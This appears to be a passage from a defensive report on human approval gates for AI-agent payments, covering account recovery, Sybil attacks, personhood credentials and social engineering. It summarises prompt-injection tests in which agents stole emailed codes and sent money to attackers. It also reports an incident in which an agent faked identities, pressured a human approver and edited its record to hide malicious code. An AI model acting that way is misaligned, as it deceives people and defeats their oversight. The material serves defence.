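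At AAL3, the private key must stay in protected hardware that cannot export it, and the user must also provide a PIN, password or biometric. The login method must not work on an impostor's website, and the user must take a deliberate action each time. A face scan alone may not count as one, because a phone's front camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else. NIST also excludes passkeys that are synced between a person's devices through a cloud account. A firm that uses passkeys for approvals should therefore check that each one stays on a single device.

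These rules are a good standard for people who can release large payments, but they let a firm adopt AAL3 without IAL3. This weakness matters most when someone loses a device.

### Replacing a lost phone

Recovery has to work for a signer who no longer has the key, so it must rely on other evidence. If that evidence is weaker than the key, an attacker can report the key lost instead of stealing it.

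NIST's rules allow this at AAL3. If the organisation checked the person's identity only at IAL1 or IAL2, the account has the same recovery rules as one at AAL2. The user can provide two recovery codes obtained in different ways, provide one code and another credential already registered to the account, or repeat the identity check. One code might be on paper and the other sent by email. An employee who saves the paper code in a computer file could give an agent everything it needs to replace a hardware key that it could not have copied.

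At IAL3, recovery requires a successful comparison with the biometric sample from the original on-site session. This is much better than a code, but the rule does not require the new comparison to take place on site. A firm should do it in person anyway, because otherwise the attacker may be able to use fake video again.

Attackers can also get codes sent to a phone through a SIM swap, in which they persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they hold. They then receive the victim's calls and codes without touching the victim's phone. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) reports that a criminal group in Brazil used fake faces to pass phone companies' security checks, took over victims' lines and got into their financial accounts. The phone companies' checks failed first, and the victims' banks had no control over them.

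NIST treats the phone network as a "restricted" way to log in, so an organisation that uses it must assess the risk and offer an alternative. NIST still allows recovery codes by text message or voice call if they expire within ten minutes. A short expiry does little against a SIM swap, because the code goes straight to the attacker.

A help desk can undo a strong login in the same way. Suppose a caller claims to be the finance manager, says they have lost their phone and asks to register a new one before a supplier's deadline. The caller knows the manager's date of birth and staff number, which anyone with access to the manager's email could probably find. If the help desk accepts those details as proof of identity, the caller can get a signer's key. The help desk should instead require the manager to come in, or send a colleague who knows the manager to meet them. If one help desk replaces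 phones for all five signers, a caller could also succeed with the same story twice and satisfy a two-of-five rule.

### An agent that answers as its owner

An agent with access to its owner's email or chat account can use it to answer approval requests, without having to fake the owner's face. The reply appears under the owner's name and photo, but a display name only labels an account, and even a verified email address shows only which mailbox sent the message.

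Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with ten models released between April and July 2026. They asked an agent to summarise its owner's email, and one message contained a prompt injection. The agent also had a wallet from the payments company Circle with a $10 spending cap. To raise or remove the cap, Circle required a code that it emailed to the owner. Agents running on seven of the ten models read the code from the inbox and removed the cap in at least one of 50 attempts. In one full demonstration, an agent then sent $1,000 to the attacker.

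A second test targeted account recovery. The agent had a web browser and access to email, but no password for its owner's Amazon account. Agents on five of the ten models reset the password with an emailed code, and one then bought a $500 camera for the attacker in a full demonstration. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models tested. That is a good reason to choose a resistant model, but a gate should not depend on that choice, because the owner can change models without telling the gate's operators. Circle has since warned in its documentation against giving agents access to email.

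A follow-up question in the same chat does not help either, because the agent can read it and may find the answer in old messages. The gate needs a signature from the registered device. A colleague who doubts a message should call a number already on file, since a number given in the message could lead to the attacker.

### Adding and removing signers safely

In-person enrolment is the best-supported remedy. It removes the remote video link that attackers exploited in the Spanish case and lets colleagues recognise the employee. But it cannot stop a dishonest administrator from registering a second phone for themselves under someone else's name.

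The firm should require two people to approve each new signer or replacement key. If one administrator can add signers alone, anyone who takes over that administrator's account can add two false signers and meet a two-of-five rule without deceiving any of the real ones. Adding a key should get at least as much scrutiny as the largest payment it could help release. Each approver should confirm the request on their own trusted device and have met the signer or spoken to them on a known number, because otherwise the second approver may simply rely on the first.

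A waiting period, during which a replacement phone might be unable to approve payments for a week, gives the real employee time to object. A sole approver should register a spare device in advance, because the wait would otherwise stop all large payments. NIST encourages people to keep at least two means of logging in, to reduce the need for recovery. It says recovery may involve long waits but sets no minimum. The argument for a waiting period rests on reasoning rather than on test results like those for liveness.

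The wait helps only if the employee hears about the change. NIST requires a notice after any recovery and after the addition of any key or other credential, and the organisation must support at least two addresses for these notices. An agent that can read the finance manager's email can also delete the warning, so one address should be outside its reach. For recovery at AAL3, NIST also requires a letter by post, which is harder for an agent to intercept but may take days to arrive, so the waiting period should be longer than the delivery time. The firm should also notify the other signers. Whenever someone changes an address, the firm should send a notice to the old one, or an attacker could redirect the warnings first.

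Removing a signer should be much easier than adding one. NIST requires organisations to invalidate credentials promptly when their holder is no longer eligible, and recommends time limits for dealing with lost or stolen devices. The staff record should trigger removal when an employee leaves or moves to a job without payment duties, and the firm should remove the spare key with the main one. One person should be able to remove a signer immediately. NIST notes that leaving a compromised key active usually does more harm than removing a good one by mistake.

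If signers are easy to remove, an attacker could report a real signer's phone stolen and then ask to register a replacement. Anyone returning to the list should therefore go through the same in-person check, two approvals and waiting period as a new signer, even if they were removed by mistake.

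## Sybil attacks and bought personhood credentials

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that a system counts as separate. For example, a thief who controls both keys for the parts supplier's $12,000 payment can provide two valid signatures that should have come from two people. The attacker may invent the identities, or buy or rent them from real people who passed every check.

### Why a stranger can pass as many people

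Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that strangers on a network generally cannot tell whether two of them are the same party unless a central authority vouches for them. In the paper's model, participants know each other only through messages, and each honest participant claims one identity, while an attacker may claim many. The model otherwise favours the defenders, because every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption.

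Without an authority, participants can check a newcomer in two ways. They can set a task that two parties could do but one could not, or they can trust the word of participants they have already accepted. Suppose an online approval service makes each applicant solve a hard computing puzzle within a minute before it accepts them as a signer. Douceur proved four results that would apply to it:

1. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest applicant can pass as ten applicants.
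2. If the service tests applicants at different times, one computer can pass any number of tests, one after another.
3. If any two accepted signers can vouch for a new one, an attacker with two accepted identities can use them to admit as many more as they like.
4. If 100 honest signers each test newcomers whenever it suits them, and the word of two is enough, an attacker with one ordinary computer can obtain 50 identities by showing a different one to each pair.

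To keep the attacker out, all applicants would need nearly equal computing power, and everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time. The number of people needed to vouch for a newcomer would also have to exceed the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. The authority must still ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur's proof does not explain how.

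Some systems depend on an authority without their designers noticing. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and therefore relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed change to the addressing rules would have removed much of the protection this gave. A gate that identifies signers by phone number relies in the same way on phone companies, which will sell one customer several numbers.

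### Named employees and verified strangers

A firm can act as the authority for its own staff. Its two-of-five rule counts only five people known to their managers, so an attacker who creates a thousand online identities gains nothing. The attacker would have to steal one of the five identities or corrupt the enrolment process, and in-person enrolment with two approvals makes both difficult.

The list can still contain duplicates. One person might have separate entries as an employee and as a contractor, or under an old and a new surname. A signer with a main device and a spare has two keys. The gate should therefore link every key to a person and count each person only once.

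A gate that accepts any verified person is much easier to attack, because the attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone. An online community might use such a gate to control a shared fund, or a company might sell human approvals to the owners of agents. A developer could also build one by accident, by checking for a human without checking which human. An attacker with a genuine credential can then supply one of the two approvals themselves.

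### What it costs to buy a quorum

Buying all the approvals pays if the total cost is less than the payment:

*k*·*c* + *e* + *p*·*L* < *V*

Here *V* is the payment, *k* is the number of approvals, *c* is the price of each credential and *e* covers other costs, such as hijacking the agent. The attacker has a chance *p* of being caught and loses *L* if caught.

Suppose the attacker wants the $12,000 and can buy the two credentials needed for $30 each. Other costs are $500, and the attacker has a 5% chance of losing $50,000. The expected cost is $60 + $500 + $2,500 = $3,060, so the attack is profitable. Raising the price of credentials would prevent it only if each one cost $4,500. If they still cost $30, the gate would need to require 300 approvals.

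The attacker spends less per payment if the credentials keep working. If two credentials approve ten fraudulent payments before someone cancels them, they cost $6 per payment.

The same formula shows why a named employee is harder to bribe. The firm knows whose key approved the payment, so the employee risks losing their job and going to prison, and will want a much larger bribe than a stranger selling an anonymous credential, who risks very little.

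The cheapest evidence an open gate might accept is a phone number confirmed by text message. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell these confirmations. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks the price of a confirmation on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one confirmation cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

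The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Regulation can therefore make fake accounts more expensive, but two Japanese confirmations still cost less than $10.

Listed prices understate the cost of a working account when confirmations fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, confirmations from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. At the average US price, with no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, because platforms can recognise and block many virtual numbers but have trouble distinguishing physical SIM cards from those of ordinary customers.

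### What a personhood credential proves

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real, unique person without revealing who. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out how such a system should work:

1. At enrolment, an issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer. The check might involve an appearance in person or a physical document. A government could, for example, offer one credential to each holder of a tax number.
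2. The person stores the credential on a device. When a website asks for evidence, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the person holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself.
3. The website sees a pseudonym that is different for each service. It can recognise a returning user and limit each person to one account, but it cannot connect that account with the same person's activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.
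4. The credential expires, or the person has to prove their identity again from time to time, which limits its use by a thief or a buyer.

Personhood credentials rely on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography. In 2026, AI found weaknesses in some current algorithms, which makes the cryptographic assumption less safe until issuers adopt post-quantum standards. The in-person check is unaffected.

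A gate could require approvals under two different pseudonyms. This would show that the credentials were issued to two people only if both came from the same issuer. Adler and colleagues would limit each person to one credential per issuer, but they favour having several issuers so that people have a choice. At a gate that accepts three issuers, one person could therefore hold three credentials and supply both approvals without buying anything.

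Even two credentials from one issuer do not show who the holders are or whether either has authority to spend the firm's money. UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* describes a similar separation at the document-signing service Docusign, where a personhood check establishes that the signer was human and separate identity companies confirm who signed. A gate needs both checks, plus a list of who may approve payments.

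The two holders may also be working for the same person. They may not have seen or understood the payment, and someone may have paid or threatened them. A personhood credential contains no information about any of this.

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose adding some of the missing information. A trusted authority certifies that a person is unique and can add facts such as membership of an institution. People also issue each other credentials that record real-world relationships. An employee could then prove a connection to a firm without giving their name. However, two people working for the same thief could truthfully confirm that they know each other, so a relationship credential is not evidence that they act independently.

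### The rented accounts on Idena

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, tried to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of its rewards. It stopped bots but could not stop operators from taking control of real people's accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman traced what happened up to May 2022 in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*.

Idena came close to meeting Douceur's conditions by testing human attention instead of computing power. Every one to three weeks, all participants took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles by choosing the order in which each set of pictures told a story. Anecdotal estimates suggest that a very quick person might pass two tests in that time, or very rarely three. Bots did not pass during the study period, although current AI models may be able to.

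The network also discouraged account sales by locking 20% of each account's rewards as a stake. Withdrawing the stake ended the account's verified status, so a seller who kept a copy of the private key could withdraw the stake after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The stake grew with the age of the account, so the most valuable accounts were the riskiest to buy. A buyer also needed someone to pass the next test, because an account that kept missing tests lost its status and its stake.

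The rule discouraged sales but not renting. An operator could keep the private key and pay the same person to return for every test. Some participants never saw their keys, so they could not withdraw the stake. Others had the key but did not know what it was for. The regular tests even gave operators a reason to maintain relationships with the people they paid.

An account usually earned only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated median wages at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator in either country could pay the local rate and keep most of the reward. In December 2020, a Russian operator reported to the Idena team finding more than 500 people to take the tests. An Indonesian operator later had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

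By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts and 48% of rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues reached these figures by examining the 31 pools of accounts that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same moment and sent all their money to one wallet, then combined pools with financial links. They did not examine another 84 medium-sized pools, so the true share may have been higher.

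The evidence is stronger on who held the keys than on what the participants understood. Operators of about 14% of accounts admitted paying people, but for many others the researchers inferred exploitation from transaction patterns and the lack of complaints. Some participants may have handed over their keys willingly. Either way, whoever holds the key can approve payments at a co-signature gate. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, but their findings reflect poorly on the network.

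Idena warned participants with messages on the test pages, but the warnings had little effect. In March 2021 it let accounts join a pool openly. Pools no longer had to run separate software for each account, but each pool had only one vote. By May 2022, people with independent accounts made up 27% of the network and held about 89% of the voting power.

A payment gate could copy this rule and count all approvals from one pool as one. This would work only for known pools. Idena's operators revealed their pools because doing so saved them money, but a thief who planned to approve a false payment would hide the pool.

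### Drawing signers at random

An open gate can make two bought credentials less useful by choosing the signers at random. If it draws two people from a pool of 10,000, an attacker who controls only two of them will almost never get both chosen. The attacker would need to control a substantial share of the pool to succeed regularly.

If one party controls a share *s* of a large pool, the chance that it holds both places is about *s*². At 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

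1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who can keep resubmitting the payment has a 63% chance of getting it approved within 100 tries. Drawing three signers reduces this to about 10%.

A 10% share is realistic. The largest operator on Idena held about 24% of the accounts in the top pools, or nearly a tenth of the whole network. If the three largest operators had worked together, their 19% share would have given them a 3.6% chance on each try and about a 97% chance over 100 tries.

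When honest signers ignore requests, the attacker's chance of success rises. Suppose the attacker's accounts always respond, but only half the honest signers do, and the gate replaces anyone who doesn't answer. The attacker's accounts, which are 10% of the pool, then make up about 18% of those who respond, and the attacker's chance of success per try rises from 1% to 3.3%.

Limiting repeat attempts helps more than enlarging the pool. When the attacker controls 10% of the pool, at least one honest person receives the request in 99% of draws and can report it. If reports lead the gate to freeze the agent after one in two failed attempts on average, the attacker's total chance of success falls to about 2%, however many attempts they planned. The gate should also send a repeated request to the same people, and recognise it by its payee and invoice. Otherwise, the attacker could change the amount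 by a cent and get a new draw.

All of this assumes the attacker cannot predict or influence the draw. If the agent's own software chooses the random number, a hijacked agent can keep trying new numbers until one selects two friendly signers.

### What the sellers of World IDs had to offer

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Its main credential, World ID, comes from a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World is offering to place Orbs in clients' offices.

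Reports of resale appeared in 2023. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite accounts of sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offering verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described allegations that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register with. Blockworks' opinion piece *Worldcoin isn't as bad as it sounds* put the price of a World ID at as little as $30, but qualified the figure with "seemingly". These reports are reasonable evidence that people advertised credentials, but not that every advertised credential worked.

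To counter resale, Worldcoin would let the original owner reclaim a sold ID by visiting an Orb again, The Block reported in 2023. The risk of losing the ID would discourage buyers, in the same way as Idena's stake. Worldcoin acknowledged that its precautions would not entirely prevent collusion. As far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, reclaiming was not yet available in December 2023, though Worldcoin had made it a priority for 2024.

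In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that verified accounts were selling for much less. *Paradigm's ZachXBT Alleges Sam Altman's Worldcoin (WLD) of Scam* (Singh, 2026) describes a screenshot of accounts priced from $0.50 each on escrow sites, which hold the buyer's money until the sale is complete.

It is not clear what those accounts were. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) repeats the phrase "black market for verified accounts" without saying how they were verified. AMBCrypto quotes ZachXBT calling them "KYC'd accounts", and KYC ("know your customer") usually refers to checks on identity documents. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World has three levels of verification: a selfie, a government ID and an Orb scan. Each company that uses World ID chooses which to require.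 Only the proof of being a unique human needs an Orb, as EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains.

The screenshot does not establish that an Orb-verified World ID costs $0.50. Neither Singh nor Basu says which verification level the $0.50 accounts had, or reports that anyone bought and tested one. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes the claims as allegations.

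The reported prices are for quite different things:

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One text-message confirmation, United States | $0.26 on average | University of Cambridge |
| One text-message confirmation, Japan | $4.93 on average | University of Cambridge |
| A World account of unknown level, April 2026 | From $0.50, untested | Singh |
| A World ID, 2023 | As little as $30, unconfirmed | Blockworks |
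| An Idena account for one test period | Usually below the $2 to $14 it earned | Ohlhaver and colleagues |

The Idena figure is an upper limit, because an operator who paid more than the account earned would have lost money. The uncertainty about the price of World credentials hardly matters for a $12,000 payment, because two would cost $1 at the lowest reported price and $60 at the 2023 price. The difference would matter a great deal to a service trying to stop people from claiming a $5 discount twice.

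### AgentKit and delegated credentials

World also lets a verified person deliberately delegate their World ID to an agent using a toolkit called AgentKit, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The agent can then prove to a website that a unique human backs it. AgentKit works with the x402 payment protocol.

The *AgentKit quickstart* from Browserbase, a company that rents out web browsers for agents, describes a check that involves a person only at registration. Someone with an Orb-verified World ID registers a wallet once in a public list called AgentBook. From then on, the agent signs a message with the wallet's key before each request. Browserbase's server checks that the message has not expired, works out which wallet signed it and looks for that wallet in AgentBook.

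The signed message contains the web address, the time, a one-time number and a statement that a real human backs the agent, but no payee or amount. The guide's setup stores the signing key in the agent's software settings, and the guide suggests that the same key can make payments. Anyone who hijacks the agent may therefore be able to use both its owner's proof of personhood and the agent's money.

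An agent can present an AgentKit proof itself, which is harmless when Browserbase uses the proof to give human-backed agents a better browser session. But if a payment gate accepted the same proof as approval, the agent could approve its own payment. The gate should treat the proof as information about who owns the agent.

Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports an AgentKit trial in which agents ordered 500 "Human in the Loop" hats from an online shop, with a limit of one per verified person. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and creating extra agents did not get anyone a second hat. The same method could help a gate add up payments by all of one person's agents, which is otherwise hard when the agents use different names. The trial is weaker evidence that AgentKit stops people from using purchased credentials, since few people would buy a World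 ID to get a hat.

World has a separate product for live approval. Its Business Wire announcement described a "human in the loop" step that developers can add to an agent's work with software from Vercel. The agent continues its task only after a human verification, and the system keeps a record. This is closer to a gate than AgentKit is, but a record that a human took part does not show that the human was one of the firm's five signers. The finding that World's app gives no guarantee about the text a person approves is another reason not to rely on it for a large payment.

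World began selling a package of its products to banks and financial firms in October 2026. Abrams (2026) reports in *World launches World ID suite for banks* that the package includes World's identity app, its deepfake check for Zoom calls and AgentKit, and that World did not name any bank using it. Early partners included the investment firms Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm had also bought World's token, so their support is weaker evidence than a purchase by a bank with no stake in the project.

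### Making credentials harder to sell or lend

Repeated face checks are the most direct response to resale. If the gate compares the signer's face with the enrolled image at every approval, a buyer who has only the credential cannot use it. World has proposed a face check on the user's own phone for this purpose. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that World acknowledges a weakness in its white paper, which is that the phone might run altered software or receive false camera images.

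Even a perfect face check would not stop an attacker from paying a credential's original owner to look at the camera, much as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles. The check would still make the attack harder, because every approval would need a living accomplice who might refuse, ask for more money or tell someone. Those difficulties could be enough to stop an attacker who wants 10,000 fake accounts, but an attacker at a two-person gate needs only two accomplices.

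The threat that a seller will reclaim an ID makes it less valuable to someone who wants to use it for years. It does little to deter a thief who needs the ID for only a few minutes, because cancelling it the next day does not reverse a blockchain payment. The gate should still require fresh proof that each credential is valid at the time of approval, which blocks credentials already reported as sold or stolen. Reissuing an ID also requires strong checks. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that an attacker with a copy of someone's iris data and a way to fool the Orb might be able to claim a new ID and cancel the real owner's.

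A deposit can punish a dishonest signer, but it has to be large. Suppose each of two signers deposits *D* and has a 50% chance of losing it after approving a false $12,000 payment. The pair's expected loss is 2 × 0.5 × *D*, or *D*, so the deposits alone deter the fraud only if *D* is at least $12,000. Few honest people would lock up that much to review other people's payments, while an organised attacker could fund the deposits for all of their rented accounts. Idena's stake only had to make a seller untrustworthy to a buyer, and small sums were enough for that.

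Privacy makes punishment harder as well. In Adler and colleagues' design, a gate can ban a dishonest signer's pseudonym but cannot identify the person behind it. Because each person gets only one credential from an issuer, a lasting ban hurts someone who wants to keep using the service, but it has almost no effect on someone who never intended to use it.

Coercion is the hardest case, because a threatened person can pass every check of face, device and identity. Some designs for electronic voting let a voter give the coercer a false credential that appears to work but does not count. This works in an election because the coercer can't tell from the total that one vote is missing, but at a two-person gate the coercer soon sees whether the money has arrived. A secret duress code could still help if it made the gate show a believable delay and alert someone, but the signer would be in danger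 once the coercer grew suspicious of the delay.

Another idea is to let people hold a spare identity. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote the blockchain developer Vitalik Buterin, who argues that a second identity should be much harder to get than the first, but that making a second one impossible to get could do harm. A person with only one identity has no fallback if someone steals it or forces them to hand it over. A payment gate cannot easily allow spare identities, because one person could then supply both approvals.

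### Where personhood credentials are worth using

There is a good case for personhood credentials when the threat is large numbers of fake accounts. Adler and colleagues mainly want to stop one person from running thousands of accounts without making everyone show a passport to use a website. Replacing a $0.26 phone confirmation with a $30 credential makes each account more than 100 times as expensive. An attacker would not pay $30 to claim a single $5 discount, but might recover the money if the same credential worked at seven different shops.

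The cost condition also sets an upper limit on the payments an open gate can protect. If two approvals cost $30 each and the attacker has no other costs and little risk of punishment, an attack becomes profitable once the payment exceeds $60. An online community with no list of employees could use such a gate for very small payments and add random selection of signers, a freeze after any refusal and a cumulative limit. For larger sums, it should choose a fixed group of signers whose identities and connections its members can check.

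A firm's five named employees are already such a group. The firm could ask them for a personhood credential as an extra check at enrolment, which might reveal that two names on the list belong to one person. If the credential replaced the list, any two people with World IDs could approve the $12,000 payment.

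## How genuine signers are deceived or worn down

A co-signature gate can release money to a thief even when every signer is legitimate and every signer's phone is uncompromised. At Bybit a false screen misled the signers, but people can also make the wrong decision when the screen is accurate. They may believe a false story about why the money is due, give in to pressure, or approve without reading because they get too many requests. These causes need different remedies. A rule to call the finance director can expose a request falsely made in the director's name, but signers who have stopped reading need fewer requests.

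### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the fraud began mid-month with a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction.

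Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but set the suspicions aside. The message led to a video call, apparently with the finance chief and several colleagues, four to six people by The Standard's account. Everyone on the call except the employee was fake, according to police comments in Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The police later explained the method in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators. They believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public online clips of the finance chief, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fake finance chief gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters then sent more instructions by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers, averaging about $1.7 million each, to five local bank accounts. According to the Macao government,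 the fraud was discovered only when staff contacted head office.

The only check the reports describe is the call. Seeing a colleague's face is a reasonable way to test a suspicious message, but the fraudsters had arranged the call, so they controlled both the message and the check. They did not need to break into anything, and Arup said its internal systems were intact. A gate with a $10,000 threshold would have held all 15 transfers for approval, but if this employee had been the approver, he would presumably have approved every one.

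A single question might have exposed the recording. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and to ask questions that test the caller's identity. Head-turning is a weaker test than it was in 2024, since the man arrested in Spain allegedly changed his face during live video checks. Questions work only if the answers aren't in messages that a hijacked agent can read.

### Losses from business email compromise

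The Arup fraud began like a typical business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Victims reported almost $3.05 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, most of it sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. That is about 15% of the $20.877 billion that IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recorded across all crime types, and only investment fraud cost victims more.

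The FBI also counted AI-enabled fraud separately for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the total at nearly $893 million from 22,364 complaints, or about $40,000 each. The true figure is probably higher, because the victim of a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Experiments with AI-written messages

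In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) split 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Of the people who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails tailored to the recipient, whether human experts tailored them or AI produced them without help. The groups were too small for the exact tie to mean much, but the gap between 12% and 54% is large.

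In a survey for *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judged AI-written phishing messages with different amounts of detail about their workplace. They found the most personalised messages more convincing than the least personalised, and were more likely to say they would click. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious. Messages that mentioned a coworker also did well, but these were all in the most personalised group, so the survey did not isolate the effect of mentioning a coworker.

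The participants knew they were in a study, and people who say they would click may not do so in practice. Researchers often accept this weakness for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also asked people how suspicious AI-written emails seemed, because testing the emails on their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns.

The finding about wrong details is the most worrying one for a payment gate. An outside fraudster has to guess who ordered the parts and when the invoice is due, but a hijacked agent can look up both in the firm's records. Its false request may therefore contain no mistakes to arouse suspicion.

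In the survey, people who would not click also became less likely to report the message rather than delete it as personalisation increased. At a gate, a signer who closes a false request without reporting it leaves the other four signers unwarned. The gate should therefore send a report automatically when a signer refuses a payment.

A fraudster can also automate the conversation that follows the first message. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes earlier controlled experiments in which AI callers obtained sensitive information from people at "substantial rates". In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with a human and an AI partner, both following a routine taken from romance scams. One added instruction overrode the safeguards that should have made the models admit they were AI, so a signer cannot rely on the other party's claim to be a real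 person.

### Pressure, including pressure from the agent

The Arup fraudsters pressured the employee by claiming that the transaction was secret, which gave the employee a reason not to mention it to anyone, and by ending the meeting hurriedly, which left little time for questions. The request also appeared to come from a very senior person. A firm can remove some of this pressure with a rule that no payment is too secret or too urgent to confirm, provided that senior managers accept being called.

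The pressure can also come from an agent that nobody has hijacked. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, much as a signer has to approve a payment. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

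Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against misuse. AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about ordinary use from so few events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation with seven models. Six often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. A signer who asks the agent whether a payment is proper may therefore get a correct answer that doesn't affect what the agent does.

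An agent trying to get a payment approved could invent colleagues or suppliers to pressure the signer. After a refusal, the signer might receive an email from "purchasing" saying that production will stop tomorrow, followed by a chat message from "the supplier". The firm should let the agent contact signers only through the approval request and block it from creating accounts. Signers who receive a message urging approval outside the approval request should verify it by phone.

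Anthropic applies a similar rule to the automatic checker that can approve or block commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the material the agent had read, the checker did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request.

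### Too many requests

Claude Code also offers the most detailed figures on approval fatigue. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company reported earlier. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan contains choices that users may reject as a matter of taste, so the two figures don't directly compare how carefully people read.

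Anthropic then tested whether people notice a bad request. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

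The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though people who get through 50 requests may also be faster and less careful to begin with. The 17% is more troubling for a payment gate, where a signer might see only 20 requests a month, because most testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests.

Payment signers might do better than the testers, who were working on practice code with nothing of their own at stake. A command is also harder to judge than a payee and an amount. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was promoting the automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment is still good evidence that a permission request alone does not make people read what they are approving.

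Tired users also look for ways to stop the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A firm should expect its signers to want a similar option, and should let only the people who set its payment rules create standing approvals.

An attacker can deliberately wear a signer down with repeated requests. In September 2022, someone who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. According to Uber's account of the breach, the contractor did not accept at first but eventually approved one request, and the attacker got in. A hijacked agent could do the same by repeatedly resubmitting a refused payment. The signer may mistake the requests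 for a software fault and approve one to make them stop.

### Trusting the agent's check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation instead of checking the evidence. It can affect someone who is fully alert and handles only one request a day. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for this bias with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

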